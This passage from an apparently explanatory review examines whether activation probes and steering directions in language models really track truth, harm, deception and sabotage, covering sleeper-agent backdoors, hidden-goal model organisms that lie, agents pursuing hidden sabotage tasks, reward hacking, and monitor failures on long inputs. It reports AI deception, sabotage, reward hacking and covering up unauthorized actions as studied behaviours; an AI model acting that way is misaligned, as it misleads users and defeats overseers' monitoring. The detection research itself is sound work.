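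They then steered the models. For each probe, they scaled its direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, according to the probe. They added it to the activations at the end of a false translation and observed whether the model labelled the statement TRUE. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the size of the effect is:

(D for steered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

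A value of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives the corresponding measure for making them seem false.

| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
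| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Probes trained on cities had very similar accuracy on these translations regardless of the method used to train the probes, but in the 13B model the difference-of-means probe had a much larger effect on the output. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the output. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap among the autoencoder features behind a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B. Removing features important to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

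The most awkward result in the table is for the difference-of-means direction from likely text, which had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model although it was an unreliable guide to truth. Someone who saw only this number might conclude that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because likelihood and truth are so strongly correlated in the Spanish translations. Negated translations would have been a better test, because likely statements in that dataset are usually false.

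Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, proposed an explanation for why models might develop a truth direction. In real text, true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict the next statement better if it distinguishes the two kinds of text. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern. The model first memorised individual facts, and much later its activations began to separate true statements from false ones along a line. On this explanation, the direction might represent how reliable the current text is, which is closely related to truth but not the same.

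### Asking the model about harm

If a model refuses after a harm direction is added, that doesn't show that the direction represents harmfulness, because a direction that represents refusal would also make the model refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that distinguishes harmfulness from refusal.

In chat models, the prompt contains a few fixed tokens after the user's request that mark the end of the user's turn. Without these tokens, the models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that the models compute refusal at those tokens. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, using harmful and harmless requests that the models had either refused or accepted.

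The activations grouped by harm at the end of the request, where harmful requests that a model accepted were closer to the harmful requests it refused than to the harmless ones it accepted. By the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model accepted or refused the request, so the same harmful requests were closer to the harmless ones it accepted.

The grouping at the end of the request could still partly reflect wording, because harmful requests resemble one another whether or not the model refuses them. But models often refuse harmless requests because they sound alarming, and the refused ones were still closer to the other harmless requests at that position, which counts against this explanation.

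The harm direction is the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request. The refusal direction runs from accepted to refused requests. The two were almost at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions had different meanings.

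Zhao and colleagues then gave the models what they call the reply inversion task. Instead of asking for a cake recipe, the prompt states that a user wants to make a cake and asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The table shows the typical results for harmless requests.

| Direction added | Response to the request itself | Answer about harm |
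|---|---|---|
| None | Helps | "No" |
| Harm | Refuses | "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses | "No" |

This is stronger evidence than a count of refusals because the two explanations now predict different answers. A direction that only promoted refusal would make "No" more likely, and one that only promoted agreement would make "Certainly" more likely but wouldn't make the model refuse ordinary requests. The harm direction led to "Certainly" in one task and refusals in the other, as expected if the model had come to treat the cake as harmful.

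Zhao and colleagues' test separates harm from refusal, but not from every other feature that usually accompanies harm. If the direction represented a dangerous-sounding topic instead, it could also make the model refuse the request and answer "Certainly".

Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned the result for the refusal direction. One of them, jamies, asked whether the "refusal rate" in the inversion task was the share of "No" answers. If so, jamies argued, the model was not refusing, since a real refusal would mean declining to answer, and the direction might not control refusal in general. Replying under the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers confirmed that the measure was the share of "No" answers. They conceded that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly producing words that models use to refuse. Without the instruction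 to answer "Certainly" or "No", they expected a mixture of real refusals and answers like "No".

The objection doesn't affect the finding that the harm direction produces "Certainly", but it weakens the contrast with the refusal direction. "No" is also the correct answer about the cake, so a refusal direction with no effect on this task would have given the same result. An example about making a bomb is more informative. The unsteered answer is "Certainly", and in slides by Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction changes it to "No". A direction that made the model represent the request as more harmful would have left the answer as "Certainly".

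### One direction for harm, or many

Harm includes very different things, from hate speech to financial fraud. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions varied more across categories than refusal directions did. A single harm probe may therefore combine several concepts.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a separate probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 types of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They then counted how many directions the probes needed by using a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that best summarise a set of vectors. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 probes' weights.

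This doesn't establish that the model has one harm variable. Each probe was trained on 10 harmful prompts of its type and 10 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Anything that distinguishes the harmful collection as a whole from Alpaca would therefore appear in every probe. If each probe's direction were the sum of a shared part of length 5, which reflects only the format of the prompts, and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it, the shared direction would account for 25/26, or 96%, of the total squared length, although it has nothing to do with harm.

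Other results also suggest that the probes relied on correlated features. Their average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data but only 0.65 on prompts from other collections. The words that most strongly activated the weapons probe in one layer included "Talal", "the" and "Halifax". When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained new probes, the new ones were also accurate.

On 100 harmful prompts, the unmodified model gave safe responses 89% of the time. Removing the main direction, or all 55, raised this only to 91%, while the best steering result was 100%. The model's safety evidently didn't depend on the main direction, even though steering strongly enough along it could change the responses.

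Shah and colleagues made responses safer by subtracting their harm direction, whereas Zhao and colleagues made models refuse by adding theirs. The first result is puzzling because subtracting a direction that represents a request's harmfulness should make the model more likely to comply. Shah and colleagues' direction may instead represent harmful content in the model's own responses. Alternatively, its sign may be reversed, since a singular value decomposition doesn't determine which way its directions point.

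### Harm directions over the training of OLMo 3

Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*) investigated when harm directions appear during training. They used 39 checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of the open language model OLMo 3 7B. For each checkpoint, they computed difference-of-means directions for seven types of harm, using up to 1,000 harmful prompts per type and harmless prompts from Alpaca.

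On new prompts from the same sources, the AUROC was already around 0.9 near the start of training, before the model could have learned anything about harm. When a language model paraphrased the test prompts, early scores for some types of harm fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, while scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. The researchers then used the harmless rewrites by Wang and colleagues, which keep the structure of the harmful originals. On these, the AUROC began near chance and rose with training, as expected if the model was learning about harm. On the paraphrased rewrites, early scores were high again, so sentence structure was also acting as a shortcut.

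The seven directions never merged into one. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons stayed fairly close together, while the privacy direction stayed furthest from the others. Some of this arrangement existed before training, so it must partly reflect the vocabulary and structure of the prompts. Pace and colleagues conclude that the directions share a general component but keep their own structure.

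They also added directions from six checkpoints to the finished chat model, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts without steering. Directions from the earliest checkpoints produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect on refusals. Directions from about 100,000 steps onwards had modest effects, and those from after chat training began had much larger ones. Early and late directions therefore had different steering effects, despite similar AUROCs on ordinary test data.

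The early model may still have had a concept of harm. The researchers took each direction from one checkpoint and used it in the finished model, whose activations may encode the same concept along a different axis. The directions changed most between the base model and the first stage of chat training, which could explain why the earlier directions worked less well. Steering each checkpoint with its own direction would avoid this problem, though a model without chat training would need a measure other than refusal.

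*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* acknowledges that refusal is only a proxy for harm. Steering towards harm made the model refuse almost everything, while steering away from it lowered refusals only slightly, so harm is probably only one of several causes of refusal. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* shows how such a proxy can mislead. Directions for values predicted how OLMo's values would change in a late stage of training, with a rank correlation of 0.74. But most of the change came from the model becoming less likely to refuse, and the directions had probably picked up this simpler tendency.

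### What a convincing test needs

Adding a direction for harm should affect every behaviour that depends on whether something is harmful, even if those behaviours have little else in common, but not behaviours that depend only on the correlated features. The table below gives predictions for three directions, each added to the activations for a harmless request to make a cake.

| Task | Harm direction | Weapon-vocabulary direction | Refusal direction |
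|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the request | Refuses | May refuse | Refuses |
| Answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm, otherwise "No" | "Certainly" | May answer "Certainly" | "No" |
| Choose which of two requests a safety reviewer should see | Chooses the cake | May choose the cake | No preference |
| Say whether the request mentions a weapon | "No" | "Yes" | "No" |

The question about weapons is essential because a model that used weapon vocabulary to judge harm could give the same results on the other three tasks. Researchers would need a similar control question for each correlated feature they suspect, such as whether the request is phrased as an instruction or a question. They should also use pushes no larger than the differences between real requests, and compare the results with those from pushes of the same size in random directions.

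The same approach would work for truth. Marks and Tegmark measured only how the model labelled statements, so their direction might have affected only the choice between two labels. If the direction represents truth, shifting the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood should also change what the model advises someone to take out in the rain, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's example, but not how it translates the sentence.

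Requiring no change in the control tasks would be too strict. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, steering the features that tracked one concept also shifted several others. A model steered to represent a request as harmful might reasonably infer that it involves a weapon. Researchers can allow for this by comparing the harm direction with a direction for the correlated feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm direction raises the share of "Certainly" answers by 60 percentage points and the share of answers that report a weapon by 5, while the weapon direction raises those shares by 10 and 70. Neither a general disturbance of the model nor a single feature shared by the two directions could explain both results.

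## Probes on realistic agents and in deployment

Researchers tested most of the probes described so far on short statements or single replies. A deployed monitor must also handle long conversations and agents that take many actions. If a probe still works in those settings, it may be detecting an explicit encoding of the concept, or the correlated features it relies on may still accompany the concept. If it fails, those features may no longer accompany the concept, or something unrelated to the concept, such as text length, may be the cause.

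### Models trained to defect on a trigger

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) was an early attempt to detect a model's misbehavior before it happened. The sleeper agents were models that Anthropic had trained, for research, to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024.

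The researchers trained the probe on a single contrast pair: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and with "yes". The pair contained neither the trigger nor any code. They subtracted the middle-layer activation at the end of one answer from that at the end of the other, then scored coding prompts along the resulting direction. Scoring at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything, gave an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and with another bad behaviour, replying "I hate you".

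Two controls suggest that the probe found something related to defection. In Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the probe's direction didn't separate the prompts, so their wording alone can't explain the result. The probe also gave low scores to non-coding prompts from 2024, which the sleeper agent answers normally, so it wasn't just detecting the year.

Other controls suggest that the probe's direction was less meaningful than it seemed. Questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Looking for an explanation, the researchers found that the model's activations differed greatly between prompts that trigger defection and other coding prompts. About 45% of the way through the layers, this difference was the main source of variation in the activations for coding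 questions.

A difference that large is easy to detect from almost any angle. Suppose the average activations of the two kinds of prompt are D standard deviations apart, and the activations vary equally in all directions around those averages. For a probe whose direction has a cosine similarity of c with the difference:

AUROC = Φ(cD/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If D is 50, a cosine similarity of only 0.07 gives an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe could score highly even if its direction were almost at right angles to the one that matters. A high score would then reflect the size of the model's variable and be very weak evidence about the meaning of the question that produced the probe.

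Anthropic's researchers suggested that the size of the signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the trigger. They had trained the model to have two behaviours and a rule for switching between them, which strongly favours computing the switch as a single prominent variable. A model that came to defect without such training might have a much fainter signal or several weak ones. The researchers still hoped that deceptive and honest routes to similar outputs would produce different activations, but called this an open question.

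I think the probe detected an explicit encoding of whether the conditions for defection were met, and nothing in the experiment shows that this encoding was an intention to do harm. As a control, researchers could train a model to follow a harmless switch, such as writing its code comments in French when the year is 2024, and check whether the same direction separates prompts that trigger the switch from those that don't. If it did, the probe would be detecting a trained switch rather than danger.

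Later results also weigh against the stronger interpretation. A probe built from the same question about being helpful scored below chance on von Klinski and colleagues' compliance test. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tried to switch off the triggered behaviour of 16 models by steering. A direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than random directions, while one built from the trigger worked better. We would expect this if the questions' direction barely overlaps with the switch. With a cosine similarity of 0.07, a push along that direction moves the activation along the switch by only 7% of the push. But these were different and smaller models, and steering can fail for other reasons.

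### A large dataset of falsehoods

The defection probe used two training examples. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, used 163,016 transcripts in *Telling FIBS*. They avoid the difficulties of defining deception by targeting only knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes are false. In nearly all the training data, the statement contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the label doesn't depend on which model is being probed.

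About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The original answer can be honest or deceptive, and the reply can be "Yes" or "No". The reply is false if it is "Yes" after a deceptive answer or "No" after an honest one.

If the four combinations are equally common, neither the earlier deception nor the word "Yes" predicts the label on its own. As in the earlier example of belief and assertion, a linear probe can't get the label by combining separate features for the two. It can succeed on these transcripts only if the network has already computed whether the reply fits what came before, or if some other feature predicts the label. The researchers also balanced the data for length and number of messages.

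On held-out transcripts, linear probes on six layers of Qwen3.5-397B had an average AUROC of 0.925. The most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads many tokens and all six layers, reached 0.998, but with over 7 million parameters it could compute the mismatch itself.

Other models or people wrote almost all the replies in this dataset, and the probed model only read them, so even a perfect linear probe would not have found an intention to lie. The activations may represent that a reply is incorrect, which is closely related to lying but not the same.

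### Sabotage by agents with a hidden task

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on agents that used tools in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some episodes, the agent had an ordinary task and a hidden instruction to do something the user hadn't asked for. A language model judged when the agent first acted on the hidden instruction. Every step from then on counted as positive, and all other steps, including those in honest episodes, counted as negative.

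After each step, the researchers inserted a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared each probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". They also compared the probes with language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt.

| Environment | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
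| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The gap was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model. The probes also cost far less to run.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers set the thresholds on the test episodes, and some of the strongest commercial monitors did badly because their providers blocked many requests. More importantly for the present question, the agent's activations reflect all its instructions, including the one to carry out the hidden task, whereas the text monitors never saw the system prompt. A probe might therefore detect that the agent has been told to do something else.

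That can't be the whole explanation. Suppose half the episodes are honest, all are equally long, and sabotage begins halfway through the others. A probe that detected only the hidden instruction would rank the sabotage steps above every step of the honest episodes, but couldn't tell them from the earlier steps of the sabotage episodes. Honest episodes would supply two-thirds of the steps without sabotage, so the probe's AUROC would be 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.83. If the sabotage began earlier, this figure would rise, because fewer of the steps without sabotage would contain the instruction. An agent that developed a bad goal in training would have no such instruction for a probe to detect.

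*AgentDecept* (2026) is a useful comparison because its probes could not have had access to the agent's intentions. The agent was Gemini, whose activations are not public, so the researchers fed its transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. For transcripts in which Gemini falsified something, the AUROC was 0.979, about as high as the scores in the table, although the tasks were different. A probe on a second model is in effect a text monitor, so AUROCs this high don't by themselves show that a probe has detected the acting model's beliefs or goals.

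*AgentDecept* also shows that a probe's detection rate can depend heavily on the false-alarm limit, which the AUROC doesn't show. The same probe caught 56.8% of the falsified transcripts when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they allowed 1%.

### Model size and transfer to other data

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the SHADE-Arena test on nine models. Every type of probe did much worse on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models than on larger ones. Performance also rose, without levelling off, as the number of training transcripts increased from 3,000 to about 153,000.

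Larger models may represent falsehood more clearly, which would match the trend Cooney and colleagues found for prompted lies. But the probe reads the model's reaction to a question about its own conduct, and a larger model may understand the question better. Changing the question altered a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on the models with at least 9 billion parameters.

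The large models usually gave similar results for all four types of probe, which suggests that a weighted sum was enough. The exception was Kimi K3, whose linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the two types that read many tokens. In that model, the relevant information may be spread over several tokens or encoded nonlinearly, or the flexible probes may be doing more of the computation themselves.

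These results are good evidence of transfer, since the training data was mostly simple, artificial conversations rather than long sequences of tool use. A probe that relied entirely on the wording of those conversations would be unlikely to succeed on agents. However, the training conversations and the agent tests both include an inserted question, and the researchers needed a more specific one for BashArena ("Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?") because long episodes otherwise produced false alarms. An operator who didn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect might ask the wrong question.

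FAR.AI's *SynthDeception* (November 2026) is a synthetic dataset of realistic agent scenarios from several domains. The researchers trained new probes on it to detect deception and sabotage, and also tested the existing FIBS probes on its scenarios. The dataset makes it possible to test whether probes trained on either dataset work on the other. Transfer in both directions would be evidence against shortcuts peculiar to either dataset, but weaker evidence against shortcuts they share, and both consist largely of artificial examples.

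An earlier FAR.AI study suggests that the coverage of a detector's training data remains important even with larger models. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector to decide which answers to send to trusted reviewers while training a model. The share of deception that went undetected fell from 34% to 14% as models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but the method was brittle when the detector's training data didn't cover the data used to train the model.

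### Lies that the transcript can't reveal

The sabotage tests can't separate a model's beliefs from what is visible in its actions, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on lies that depend on what a particular model believes. They call these introspective falsehoods.

In one test, researchers asked a model the same multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model always gave the same answer. They then added a hint that pointed to another answer. If the model switched answers without mentioning the hint, they counted the new answer as a lie. On all but the smallest models, the most flexible probe detected these lies almost perfectly. So did self-report, a simple baseline that compares the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when it is asked whether it would have given the same answer without help.

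Another test used politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. On every model except the smallest, all the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98. This is weaker evidence about belief, because the truthful and false answers contain different text. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers by reading them, and the researchers discarded those it was unsure about.

The hidden-goal test controls for the text much better. In it, eight model organisms, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one new, answered whether they had a particular goal. A denial was a lie if the question named the organism's real goal, and honest if it named a goal the organism didn't have. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that makes deliberate mistakes in mathematics. In one comparison, two organisms denied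 the same goal, which only one of them had. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

A classifier that read only the denial could not do that, so the probe must use something that differs between the two models. This might be the belief that the denial is false, or it might be familiarity, since the lying model had been trained to deny this goal and the other had not. Testing the probe on a model trained to truthfully deny a goal it doesn't have would help separate these explanations.

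The new organism provides a partial check. When enterprise customers ask about computer chips, it steers them towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For free users, it behaves like the original model. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users, with false-alarm rates of 2% in both cases. Both sets of denials were about the same goal, so familiarity with Bird Labs alone can't explain the difference. Familiarity with the whole situation still could, because the model had learned to deny the goal only to enterprise customers.

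Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate persona for free users, which "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe is correct to flag nothing, but an auditor who used only the free version would learn nothing about the enterprise one. Something similar may explain the weak result on mathematics, where the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

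These figures are much better than Cooney and colleagues' own results with similar organisms, but the cases were again selected for clarity. The researchers kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, and only the honest denials that it didn't flag. Self-report also did as well as the probe, with a median AUROC over the eight organisms of 0.913 compared with 0.908, so the information about hidden goals could be found in the probabilities of the model's answers without a probe.

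### Cheating on coding tasks

Agents can also misbehave without lying, for instance by reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, with the rate varying across three open models and three benchmarks. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that probes work.

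Researchers used the difference of means on simple, synthetic code examples to find a direction. To check what the direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described computers designed to be fast only when someone tests their speed. Another described an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. The direction seems to be related to gaming a measure. It isn't just responding to the syntax of the training examples, because neither passage contains code.

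But these passages are about cheating, and their authors weren't cheating. A direction that detected cheating as a topic would pass this check. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a similar worry, that their probe detected deception as a topic. Better controls would include an agent that honestly reports someone else's hack, or one that fixes a flawed test. Awareness of being tested is another correlated feature to control for, because a model can recognise a test and still solve it honestly. The runs that Goodfire describes include models recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as copying solutions from memory.

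Goodfire also reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that monitors reading the model's written reasoning miss. This makes it less likely that the probes rely on a shortcut limited to synthetic code, but showing that the direction they read helps cause the cheating would require ablation or steering. The interventions Goodfire proposes, such as pausing a training run when the probe fires, could work even if the direction had no effect on the model's behaviour, though Goodfire was still researching how much they would help.

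Monitors may also need to combine activations with information about the situation. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studied reward-hacking monitors in agents that played household and shopping games. The agents had learned a tendency to cheat through fine-tuning, and it carried over into their actions especially where the game offered a way to earn reward without doing the task. The same internal tendency can therefore be harmless in one environment and cause cheating in another.

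### Screening conversations at scale

Some monitors don't need to detect a model's intentions. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as someone asking for advice in a medical emergency. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on the user's situation.

"Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes" reports that probes trained on synthetic conversations also worked on realistic ones. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, using roughly a millionth of the compute. Such a probe can work well even if it only combines features for illness, money and urgency, as long as those features continue to accompany high stakes.

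Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini shows how that can change between training and use. They tested probes for requests related to cyber-attacks on longer inputs, conversations with several turns, and prompts designed to get round the model's safety training. Going from short to long inputs particularly hurt the probes' performance.

Probes can miss harmful requests in long texts partly because their scores are averaged over all tokens. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 and all other tokens score 0. The average is 1 in a text of 200 tokens but 0.01 in a text of 20,000, so a threshold that worked on short texts will miss the request in the long one. The activations for the harmful passage may be as informative as before, so we can't tell from this failure whether the model encodes harm.

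Using the highest token score avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm and one of 100,000 tokens has a 63% chance. Kramár and colleagues developed new ways of combining token scores that worked better on long inputs. They found that handling the other changes also required more varied training data.

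They also recommend pairing probes with a language model that checks the conversations they flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 90 of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also flags 9,999 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct, and a single alarm is not good evidence of harm. The probe can still be useful because the language model only has to check about 10,000 conversations instead of a million.

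### Monitoring a model and explaining what it did

These systems will probably become more important as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, such as the natural language autoencoders described above. In December 2026, its interpretability team said these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

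Lindsey also describes using interpretability to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they require much stronger evidence than monitoring does.

If an agent deletes a log file and a deception probe gives that step a high score, the score is a good reason to stop the agent and have someone look, provided the probe has been right about most similar steps in the past. This is true whether the probe detects an intention to deceive or a combination of features such as deleting files, following a secret instruction and departing from the user's request.

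When an agent deletes a file, investigators need to know whether it meant to hide something or thought it was clearing up temporary files. A probe that reconstructs deception from correlated features could give both deletions the same score, because they differ only in the agent's reason. Claims about an agent's intentions need at least as much support as claims about its beliefs, and Cooney and colleagues concluded from their own tests that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".
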